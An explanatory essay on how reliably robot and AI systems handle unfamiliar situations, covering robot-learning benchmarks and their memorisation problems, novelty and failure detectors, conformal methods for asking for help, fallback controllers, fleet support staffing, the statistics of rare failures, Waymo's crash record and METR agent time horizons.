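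Figure's Helix 2.5 model succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to Леви in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*. Figure had first trained it on a large collection of videos of people going about daily life. An identical network without that first stage succeeded in 8.3% of trials according to Леви, and 9% according to Infobae. Since nothing else differed, the videos account for nearly all of the success. The collection grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, so it gains 400 hours, the amount of household robot data used to train π0.5, in under 12 minutes. This comparison somewhat overstates the value of the videos, because film of a person contains no motor commands.

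A robot that completes 56% of whole tasks may still be quite reliable at each step. If it puts away each of 15 toys with 96% reliability, for example, it clears the room 54% of the time. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that a product would have to complete its tasks close to perfectly, so a robot with a 56% score is still a long way from being one.

Developers still train models for particular jobs. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), Physical Intelligence offers customers its latest models and a service for uploading their own data and adapting the model to each application.

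### Learning the task or memorising the test

Tests in real homes are expensive and hard to repeat, so most researchers compare models in simulation. The usual benchmark is LIBERO, in which a robot arm moves household objects on a table. Leading models succeed in well over 90% of episodes, but Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks were the same as the training tasks, except for differences in starting position too small for a person to see.

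The team first tried crude changes to a task in which the arm was told to pick up the salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm took the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on the empty spot. When they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, the arm still carried out the original task. One model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but failed when given both tasks in a single instruction.

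LIBERO-PRO is a benchmark built from such changes. It alters the appearance or position of the objects, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings, while keeping every task possible. Of three models that scored above 90% on the original benchmark, two fell to zero on one set of tasks when the objects changed places, and the third, π0.5, fell to 38%.

*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) compares π0.5 with a model that reasons before it acts and was also trained on LIBERO alone. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports a third set of scores, for a newer vision-language-action model.

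| Change to the test | π0.5 | HABILIS Brain 0 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction reworded | 95.8% | 93.0% | 73.3% |
| Objects altered | 96.0% | 71.9% | 60.2% |
| Objects' positions swapped | 20.8% | 18.1% | 57.5% |
| Different task in the same scene | 0.8% | 21.5% | 57.4% |
| **Average** | **53.3%** | **51.1%** | **62.1%** |
| **Worst case** | **0.8%** | **18.1%** | **57.4%** |

The results in the first two rows don't show whether a policy understands the task or is replaying a memorised movement, because the old movement is usually still correct when only the wording or the colour of a bowl has changed. Swapping the objects or changing the task makes the old movement wrong. π0.5 failed in about four-fifths of episodes after a swap and in nearly all of them after a change of task. The reasoning model is the least reliable of the three on the easy changes, but the only one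 that succeeds more than half the time on the hard ones. A buyer comparing only the averages would see a 9-point gap between it and π0.5, but the worst-case gap is almost 57 points.

These findings are consistent with π0.5's results in real homes, because the benchmark tests a version trained further on LIBERO, where memorising improves the score. *MINERVA* (2026) shows how little the original benchmark requires. A network with under a million parameters, given a task number instead of an instruction, succeeded in 94.6% of episodes across 89 LIBERO tasks. When the lighting changed, networks of this kind succeeded in at most 6.5% of episodes, and enlarging them to five million parameters did not fix the problem.

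Ai and colleagues explain that if a robot always does the same thing in a given scene, a model trained on the recordings will often ignore the instruction, because it can predict the right action without it. They tested π0.7 by reversing a familiar chore, telling it to put the rubbish in the bin for dirty dishes and the dishes in the rubbish bin. It followed such instructions much more often than its predecessors did.

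### Changes that leave the task alone

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks in seven categories: object layout, camera position, the arm's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. Most of the variants left the task itself unchanged, but success still fell steeply for many of the models. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose.

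Rewording the instructions did less damage, apparently because the models made little use of them. OpenVLA-OFT, another of the models, did about as well on one set of tasks with a blank instruction as with the proper one. When the team asked for a different object in the same scene, the model's success rate dropped nearly to zero.

In 2,000 trials per combination, Fei and colleagues consistently found that two changes at once reduced success more than their separate effects would predict. As an invented example, if moving the camera leaves 60% of normal success and changing the starting pose leaves 40%, independent effects would together leave 24%. Testing disturbances one at a time therefore overstates how well a policy will do when several occur together, as they would when a robot moves to another ward.

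The team then trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) and the *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026) report higher scores for later models.

| Model | Camera moved | Different starting pose | Objects rearranged | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 55.6% | 21.7% | 68.7% | 67.9% |
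| The same, with training on altered scenes | 92.8% | 30.3% | 77.6% | 79.5% |
| π0.5 | 60.7% | 83.2% | 85.2% | 84.7% |
| iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni | 84.8% | 85.5% | 91.2% | 89.6% |

The extra training nearly solved the camera problem but hardly helped with the starting pose. Cui and colleagues found that it gave no protection against faults that leave the images unchanged. Like domain randomisation, the training helped mainly with what the designers had thought to vary. The two later models reached 83% and 86% on the starting pose, and iFLYTEK's had no training on the benchmark's variants.

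A policy can score highly here without being able to adapt to a changed task. In these tests, π0.5 succeeds in about 85% of LIBERO-Plus episodes but in less than 1% of those in which LIBERO-PRO changes the task. *StellaVLA* (2026) shows a similar split within LIBERO-Plus. Its model receives a demonstration of the task along with the camera images, which raised its average by 10.1 points to 85.1%. The gain was 23.5 points when the camera had moved but only 0.1 when the objects had moved, because the demonstration then showed the objects in the wrong places.

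### Adding memory, a planner or a practice run

Several teams have improved scores on the harder half of LIBERO-PRO by adding to an existing robot model. *PREM* (2026) gave π0.5 a memory of what it had recently seen and done. On tasks with the objects' positions swapped, this raised average success from 25.7% to 43.1%. Most of the gain came from one of the four sets of tasks, where success rose from 16.2% to 67.4%.

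*AgenticRoboRL* (2026) used a language model as a planner to direct an unchanged robot model. Over 800 episodes with swapped positions or changed tasks, the robot model alone succeeded in 50.0%. Adding a small planner with no special training lowered the success rate to 18.1%, while a planner three times as large, also without special training, raised it to 57.9%. The small planner reached 65.1% after learning to imitate the larger one, and 71.0% after further training with reinforcement learning. Some of that gain may come from knowledge of these particular tasks, because the larger planner had a memory of them during the runs that the small one imitated.

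In *Harness VLA* (2026), the system explores each task once, stores what it found, and is then scored on ten new arrangements of the same task. The score therefore measures how well the system handles variations on a task it has already tried. A hospital could reasonably give its robot a supervised practice run on every new ward, but it couldn't do so before an unexpected emergency such as a burst pipe.

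## Recognising novelty and choosing to stop, ask or continue

The hospital robot gets no chance to practise for a burst pipe, but it could still stay out of the water if it detected something unusual about the corridor and stopped or called for staff. To do this, it needs a detector that reacts to unfamiliar situations, a rule for what to do after an alarm, and a fallback that works where the alarm occurs. Suppose the hospital has now added a camera pointed at the floor, since no detector can recognise a flood from readings that are the same whether the floor is wet or dry.

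### Three kinds of detector

One kind of detector measures how far a new input lies from the training data. Engineers usually compare features, the numbers that a network calculates from an image in its last layers, because raw pixels vary too much. Suppose one feature of the hospital's images is the brightness of the ceiling lights and another is the brightness of the floor. Each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation r is 0.9 because the floor reflects the lights. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes the correlation into account. For feature values x and y,

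distance² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

Bright lights over a bright floor (2 and 2) give 4.2, while bright lights over a floor darkened by murky water (2 and −2) give 80, although neither 2 nor −2 is unusual by itself.

The distance can only reflect features that the network has learned. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar picture in only 53.7% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. Irrelevant features cause false alarms, for example when walls have been repainted. Removing such features improved detection in larger networks by more than 10 percentage points on average, but Li and colleagues needed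 examples of the novel pictures to choose which features to remove. A choice that helped with one collection of novel pictures made detection worse on others.

Another kind of detector treats disagreement among several models as a sign of unfamiliar input. Engineers might train five networks on the same data from different random starting points. These networks would not disagree about the glass door, however. If they switch from "stop" to "drive" at clear distances between 0.9 and 1.1 metres, the false reading of 10 metres makes all five output "drive" with near certainty. Models can also disagree harmlessly, for example when there are several good ways to pick up a cup.

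A version that needs less computation compares one model's plans with each other. Many robot policies plan a series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) measures the mismatch in the overlap and raises an alarm if it persists. This works well when a robot moves jerkily, but if the plans stay consistent, it misses a policy that stops for no reason or ignores its instruction.

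Detectors based on prediction error use a model to forecast the next camera image and compare the forecast with what the camera records. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained such a model only on normal runs and used both its error and its estimate of its own uncertainty as alarm signals. In a simulation of a robot pushing a T-shaped block, the uncertainty generally rose when they recoloured the block or reduced its friction. No single image shows a change in friction, so a detector needs a record of recent movements to find it. They also tested the model on a real two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre. Its failure detection rate was 3.8% better than the next-best trained detector's, with about a twentieth as many trainable parameters.

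However, a dangerous scene can be easy to predict. Still water looks much the same from one image to the next, so the prediction error may be small once the flood fills the view. A visitor who turns round suddenly is hard to predict but usually harmless. The robot also gets the error late, because it has to move before it has a new image to compare.

### Tests on real robots

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared seven monitors on a real robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. The paper's own monitor, also called ReAP, scores the current image for signs of failure and predicts where the robot's proposed movements will lead. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs that set off an alarm and the share of successful runs that did not; guessing scores 50%.

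| Monitor | Main signal | Cloth | Plates | Cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCEL | Uncertainty in generating movements | 63.9% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| STAC | Disagreement among sampled plans | 61.3% | 72.1% | 54.6% |
| FIPER | Unfamiliar images and uncertain movements | 51.3% | 75.9% | 80.0% |
| RND | Difference from successful runs | 66.4% | 72.1% | 69.5% |
| LogpZO | Difference from successful runs | 65.0% | 89.3% | 63.2% |
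| SAFE-MLP | The policy's internal features | 68.8% | 89.2% | 68.1% |
| ReAP | Current image and predicted outcome | 71.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% |

ReAP averaged 80.4% and the next best monitor 75.4%. These results probably overstate how well the monitors detect novelty, because the team trained and calibrated them on runs of the same three tasks. ReAP and SAFE-MLP also learned from failed runs, and no such recordings are available for a situation that nobody foresaw.

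Earlier alarms tend to be less reliable. In simulation, a monitor called Diff-DAgger raised its first alarm only 16% of the way through failed runs, on average, but its balanced accuracy was 53%. With a different robot model, FIPER reached a balanced accuracy of 81%, but its first alarm came 81% of the way through (counting a missed failure as 100%). An alarm that late may come after the robot has already made its mistake, such as dropping a plate.

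Combining detectors helps when they miss different things. Seligmann and colleagues added a distance measure to their check of successive plans and tested the combined method on six real tasks, with two robot models and roughly 80 runs for each policy. The distance measure tended to do better when a robot endlessly repeated a failed movement. The combined method ranked in the top three of the six methods compared in nearly every test, and added less than 3% to the computing time.

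### Why most alarms are false

Even a much better detector than these would give mostly false alarms if novel situations are rare. Suppose that one situation in 10,000 is novel, and that a detector catches 99% of the novel ones and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. Among a million situations:

- 100 are novel, and 99 of them set off the alarm
- 999,900 are ordinary, and 9,999 of them set it off too

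Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about one in a hundred. For half of the alarms to be real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

A second detector with the same error rates can reduce false alarms if its errors are independent of the first one's. If the robot reacts only when both give an alarm, about 98 real alarms and 100 false ones remain. The second detector adds little if the same things, such as a Christmas tree in the corridor, cause false alarms in both.

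By the same arithmetic, an alarm is less likely to be real as the robot improves. The plate-stacking robot failed in 25% of its runs. If its monitor caught 90% of failures and gave false alarms in 10% of successful runs, which would fit its score in the table, 75% of its alarms would be real. If a better policy failed in only 1% of runs, about 8% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

A false alarm matters less if the response to it causes little disruption. When one alarm in a hundred is real, stopping is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents is at least about a hundred times as bad as a needless stop. A three-second pause to take another picture is easily justified when there may be deep water ahead, but calling a technician every time may not be. The robot can therefore slow down and look again before it calls anyone. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues,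 2020) suggests that a delivery vehicle in a factory yard could gently prod an unknown object to find out whether it is only an empty box. The paper also notes that a machine may need sensors for this that its normal work doesn't require.

### Asking when several actions remain plausible

Sometimes the scene is familiar but the right action is unclear. If a person asks a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter has a metal bowl and a plastic one, the robot should ask which. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask. This statistical method turns a model's unreliable probabilities into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one.

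The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model lists four possible next actions, and the program adds "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability.
2. Before the robot goes into use, people mark the right answer in a set of example scenes, called the calibration set. The program gives each scene a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
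3. The program sorts the N scores. For a permitted error rate ε, the threshold q is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
4. In a new scene, the program keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks.

With 19 example scenes and a permitted error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the program keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.5 and the metal one 0.3, the program keeps both and the robot asks.

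The guarantee holds because, if the new scene comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the set contains the right answer. This doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. When Ren and colleagues tried a weaker language model that was biased towards certain answer letters, it still chose the right plan as often as the target required, but it asked for help in 86% of trials instead of 67%.

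Those figures come from a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. KnowNo chose the right plan in 87% of trials, compared with 62% for a robot that never asked. It completed the task in only 76% of trials, because the guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and the arm can still fail to carry it out. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly.

The system in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) samples ten possible movements from the robot's policy, predicts the outcome of each and describes the outcomes in words. A language model then compares the descriptions with the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If several options remain, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the controls and later trains on the correction.

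When the task was to put a cup into one of two bins, the policy alone succeeded in 35% of trials, and the complete system, after training on the corrections, succeeded in 85%. Human help took up 6% of the steps, counting each question as one step, compared with 16% for a system that called for help whenever several models disagreed. The test instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions, so the experiment did not test unfamiliar requests.

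Another approach sets the threshold by the outcome of whole tasks. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a small network to estimate how far the robot's next movement will differ from an expert's. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, the expert supplies the movement instead. To choose the threshold, the program runs the calibration tasks with each candidate value and counts the failures. It accepts a value only if the failures are so few that the count would be very unlikely if the true failure rate were at the permitted limit.

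This makes the test strict. With 100 calibration tasks, a 10% limit on the failure rate, ten candidate thresholds and a 10% risk of wrongly accepting any of them, a candidate may fail at most 3 tasks. In simulation, the method raised the average success rate by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points compared with the same kind of system without expert help.

### A guarantee for familiar cases

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases closely enough that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference, a condition called exchangeability. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, describe it as hard to verify and often violated in practice. Ward and colleagues list ordinary reasons why it fails for robots, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behaviour.

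Prediction sets can become much less reliable when the data shift. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined predictions from COVID-19 data, where the sets were meant to contain the right answer in 90% of cases. They did so in 83.6% to 99.9% of cases in validation, and in 12% to 100% after the data had shifted. The same counting argument applies to robots, although the study did not test any.

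A novel situation violates, almost by definition, the assumption that new scenes resemble the calibration scenes. If no calibration scene had water on the floor, the model may give "drive on" a probability of 0.97 in a flooded corridor. That leaves only one option, so the robot drives on without asking. The option "not listed here" helps only if the model gives it enough probability.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average, like those of learning theory, so a robot can meet its target and still fail in every flood. Failure monitors that use conformal prediction have a different gap. Ward and colleagues set their threshold using normal runs alone, which limits how often a normal run sets off a false alarm but not how many failures the monitor misses.

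### Handing over to a simpler controller

A machine can also monitor for danger directly, without detecting whether the situation is new. In an arrangement often called the Simplex architecture, a complex controller, such as a neural network, normally drives the machine. A simple controller runs alongside it, limited to basic actions such as braking in a straight line so that engineers can verify its behaviour mathematically. A monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe, and hands over control just before it no longer could.

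For braking, the check is a short formula. If v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and b the braking rate, the robot needs a stopping distance of

v × t + v² / (2b)

A machine moving at 1 metre per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 1 metre per second squared, needs 0.7 metres to stop. The monitor has to take over before the clear distance ahead falls below that, with a margin for sensor noise and for the time until its next check. At 0.6 metres, even a perfect simple controller could not stop the machine in time.

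A runtime monitor can protect a robot without anyone having to understand its neural network. If the network steers the robot at a wall, the monitor will stop it whether the cause is a faulty chip, a glass door or something nobody finds, provided that the distance reading is right. The monitor can therefore protect against unforeseen causes of a danger, but only if somebody listed that danger. A monitor that checks only the distance to obstacles will let the robot roll into the flood. The proof also depends on the braking rate. If a wet floor reduces that rate to a quarter of the assumed value, the stopping distance grows from 0.7 to 2.2 metres and the handover comes too late.

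### Where a machine can stop

The simple controller needs a safe state to bring the machine to. Regulators call the state at the end of a safe stop a minimal risk condition, and which state has the lowest risk depends on the surroundings. Marron and colleagues propose giving machines general rules such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down", with the details set separately for each type of machine. On a factory floor this rule may mean stopping immediately, but on a highway it may only mean driving more slowly.

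Stopping is nearly always safe for the hospital robot in an empty corridor, but it may not be for a car on a freeway. Suppose a driverless car stops in its lane just beyond a bend, and the driver behind sees it from 100 metres away while travelling at 30 metres per second (about 108 km/h). With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the driver needs 120 metres to stop and hits the car at about 56 km/h. A car that stops in front of a fire engine may be in no danger itself, but it delays help for people who are. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its fallback is to keep flying, find a runway and land, which takes more working equipment and more skill than braking.

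To stop safely on the road, a car therefore needs enough steering, braking and power to reach the shoulder, working sensors to find a gap in the traffic, and working lights to warn other drivers. A single fault that disables both normal driving and the fallback leaves the car without a fallback when it needs one. The software must also keep track of the next stopping place, because a car that starts looking only after the alarm may be on a bridge without a shoulder.

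People then need to be able to deal with the stopped machine. Marron and colleagues suggest that it should show who owns it and let others take control, even if it has lost its connection. They also suggest that an autonomous taxi should help its passenger find another way to travel. After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo reported that it had trained more than 25,000 first responders to interact with its cars.

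### How many people it takes to answer

A machine that asks for help needs somebody free to answer. Suppose a company runs 800 driverless cars, each car asks a question once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. That is 24,000 seconds of work per hour, enough to occupy about 7 people. If each car asks every five minutes instead, the work occupies 80 people.

The false-alarm rate largely determines this workload. If each car meets 100 situations an hour and its detector gives false alarms in 1% of them, the car will ask for help about once an hour. If one situation in 10,000 is novel, only about eight of the 800 questions per hour will concern something new, and the rest will concern ordinary traffic. A helper who has approved 99 harmless crossings in a row may well approve the hundredth without looking properly.

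If the cars need help for unrelated reasons, and an average of 6.7 need it at once, 15 helpers would be ample, because more than 15 cars would need help less than 0.2% of the time. As the fleet grows, the margin a company needs above the average shrinks relative to that average, because random peaks and lulls in different places partly cancel out.

This advantage disappears when the cars all need help for the same reason. Suppose a power cut makes each of the 800 cars need help every five minutes, not counting time spent waiting. The 15 helpers can still answer only 30 cars a minute, so they take almost 27 minutes to get through them all, and each car spends nearly 22 of those minutes waiting. Averaging over more cars from the same city doesn't help, because their traffic lights go out too. Hiring 80 helpers would solve the problem, but most of them would have nothing to do on any other day.

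A company can save its helpers work by giving many cars the same answer, as Waymo now does by sending its fleet information about power cuts. That works only if somebody recognises the shared cause quickly and the same answer is right for every car. The company can also decide in advance what a car does while it waits. A car beside an empty stretch of kerb can park without asking, while cars standing in an intersection or in front of an ambulance are answered first. If there are 30 such cars, 15 helpers can answer them all within a minute.

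## What tests and operating records show about rare situations

The number of helpers a fleet needs depends on how often its machines meet situations they can't handle, and that rate is hard to measure when such situations are rare. Suppose the hospital robot has made 1,000 deliveries without a failure. The chance of that record would be 61% if the robot's true failure rate were one in 2,000 deliveries, and still 14% if the rate were one in 500.

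### How many successes it takes

If each delivery fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers commonly rule out any p that would make the clean record less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, so

p ≈ 3/n

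After 1,000 clean deliveries, the hospital can therefore claim a failure rate of at most 0.3%. Ten clean trials, a common number in tests of real robots, only rule out failure rates above 26%. (The shortcut overestimates this bound at 30% because p is no longer small.) One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this rule to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Cars that sometimes fail need far more miles, as the report's other results show:

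| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The last row allows a one-in-five chance that the test misses a real improvement. If the cars' death rate were only 5% lower than that of human drivers, showing the difference would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test driving before selling rides.

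The rule also assumes that the machine and its surroundings stay the same. A company that updates its software every few weeks is testing a series of slightly different machines, and miles driven before an update count as evidence about the new version only if the update has made nothing worse.

### Kinds of situation nobody has met yet

A clean record doesn't reveal how many kinds of situation the robot has yet to meet. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, gives a surprisingly simple answer:

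chance that the next situation is of an unseen kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of situations seen)

Suppose the hospital's log holds 2,000 interruptions, which a technician has sorted into kinds such as a trolley in the way or a door ajar. If 40 kinds appear only once, the chance that the next interruption is of a new kind is about 40/2,000, or 2%.

This works because each interruption in the log can be compared with the other 1,999. Its kind is missing from them exactly when that kind occurred only once. Comparing every entry this way gives 40 "new" interruptions out of 2,000.

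The share of situations that are of a kind the robot has not met falls with experience, at a rate that depends on how common the rare kinds are. Suppose the k-th most common kind makes up 0.61/k² of all situations, where 0.61 is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. After n situations, the robot has probably met most kinds whose share is above 1/n, and the kinds it has not met make up about 0.69/√n of all situations. This unseen share falls tenfold each time the number of situations grows a hundredfold, from about 7% after 100 situations to 0.7% after 10,000 and 0.07% after a million.

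The amount of experience needed for a tenfold reduction depends heavily on the exponent. If the shares fell as 1/k³, it would take about 32 times as much experience, but with an exponent of 1.5 it would take a thousand times as much. A company can estimate the exponent from its own logs by checking how the share of kinds seen only once shrinks as the log grows.

This model suits an open setting such as a city, where the list of rare kinds of situation has no obvious end. It works poorly for a fenced-off factory cell, which may offer only a few hundred kinds of situation, so a robot can eventually meet them all. The model also assumes that the mix of situations stays constant and that the observations are independent. The 829 Waymo cars that drove through San Francisco's blackout were closer to one observation than to 829, so a log that counted them separately would overstate the fleet's experience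 of blackouts.

Someone also has to decide which situations count as the same kind. The useful grouping puts together situations that call for the same response. If every extra detail made a new kind, so that "flooded street at night with a stalled van" was different from "flooded street", every situation would be unique and the estimate would always be 100%.

A machine may handle a situation correctly even if it has never seen that kind before. If U is the share of situations that are of unseen kinds, and m is the chance that the machine gets one of these wrong, then unseen kinds cause failures in a share U × m of all situations. Under the 1/k² model, cutting m from 100% to 10% reduces these failures as much as a hundredfold increase in experience, which is a strong reason to work on generalisation instead of only collecting more miles. But m is an average, and it may be much higher for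 the strangest situations than for those that resemble something in the training data. U × m also excludes failures in familiar kinds of situation that the machine keeps getting wrong.

### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo has the largest operating record of any driverless fleet. Through June 2026, its cars drove 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 183 crashes against an expected 1,024. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, it calculates 3 against an expected 58.

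Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the federal regulator. It calculates the human crash rate from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It then raises the human rate for injury crashes, because people fail to report about 32% of them to the police. This adjustment increases the estimated reduction in injury crashes, compared with human drivers, from about 74% to 82%. The estimated reduction in crashes where an airbag opened is also 82%, without any such adjustment.

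Chance can't explain a difference of this size. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 96 crashes are enough to pin down a rate to within 20%, and Waymo has nearly twice as many. The reduction varies with the type of crash, however:

| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
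| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Rear-end crashes improved least, probably because the driver behind causes most of them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an outside study, found 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. The Waymo car was in front in 13 of them.

Three researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, read the reports of 977 incidents involving several companies' cars from 2021 to 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, which removed many trivial scrapes that human drivers would never report. Waymo's cars had 64 of the remaining crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than for human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes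 was 81% lower.

The check is only partly independent, because both the mileage and the crash reports came from Waymo. Judging which incidents a person would report is subjective, though Teoh and colleagues counted the doubtful ones against the cars. About half the cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. The injury figure therefore somewhat overstates the cars' driving skill, but this doesn't affect the 68% figure.

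The two analyses differ most over San Francisco. Waymo's rate for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS rate is 1.27. Waymo concentrates on the dense districts where its cars drive and adds unreported crashes, whereas the IIHS team used police-reported crashes from the whole urban area. Even the comparison least favourable to the cars, Waymo's own count of 0.67 against the IIHS human rate, shows 47% fewer injury crashes. The finding that the cars have fewer injury crashes is therefore solid, but the size of the reduction depends on which human drivers they are compared with. Both benchmarks include drunk and distracted drivers, so neither shows that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

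The record is still too short to draw conclusions about deaths. The total of 271.3 million miles is close to the 275 million in the table above, but the table's figure applies only to a fleet with no fatal crashes. Waymo doesn't publish deaths as a separate category because it considers its mileage too low for a meaningful comparison.

### A good average and a repeated failure

California barred Waymo from its freeways because the company's cars entered closed lanes there in autumn 2026. This does not conflict with the crash comparison, which covers only surface streets. The incursions also injured nobody, so they would not have changed the injury rate even if they had happened on surface streets.

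A dangerous flaw can have little effect on the average injury rate. Suppose the cars meet a certain kind of closure once per million miles and drive into it every time, and one incursion in a hundred injures somebody. The cars would do this about 271 times in 271 million miles, but it would add only 0.01 to an injury rate of 0.67 per million miles, and the headline figure would still be an 82% reduction.

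Waymo argues that its crash rate could not be so low if its cars were unable to handle many of the challenges people face over a lifetime of driving. The argument holds for common challenges that often hurt people, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but it is weak for rare ones. A situation that occurs once in 10 million miles would have come up about 27 times in the whole record. Even if the cars handled all 27, that would only rule out failure rates above about 10%, by the rule for clean records.

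All of Waymo's cars run much the same software, so if one misreads a road closure, thousands of others could make the same mistake, whereas one person's mistake shows little about how the next driver will behave. The software failure recurs until engineers fix it, although a good update fixes every car at once. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute's president says the cars are safer than people "on a limited scale", but that the current reporting system can't monitor a large expansion continuously.

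### Software agents: half the time or nearly always

Software agents are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Researchers can at least give them the same task repeatedly, whereas a car company can't replay the same traffic on the same street.

The best-known measure of these agents is the time horizon. To calculate it, the evaluation group METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is one half. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months.

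Models can complete only much shorter tasks when higher reliability is required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that in December 2025 the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. METR (2026) later raised the 50% figure by 11%. If the fitted curve held at higher success rates, the 99% horizon would be about 7 seconds. That estimate is not reliable, because it extends the curve far beyond the data, but it shows how little a 50% horizon tells us about near-certain success.

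According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, there is no official 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The rule for clean records also implies that many tasks are needed, since it takes about 300 successes without a failure to show 99% reliability. METR expects the horizon at high reliability to grow at a similar pace to the 50% horizon, as the 80% horizon has. If both the 50% and 80% horizons double every 3.6 months, and the gap between them is as wide as it was for Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon will reach today's 50% horizon in about a year.

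An agent with a 50% success rate can also succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

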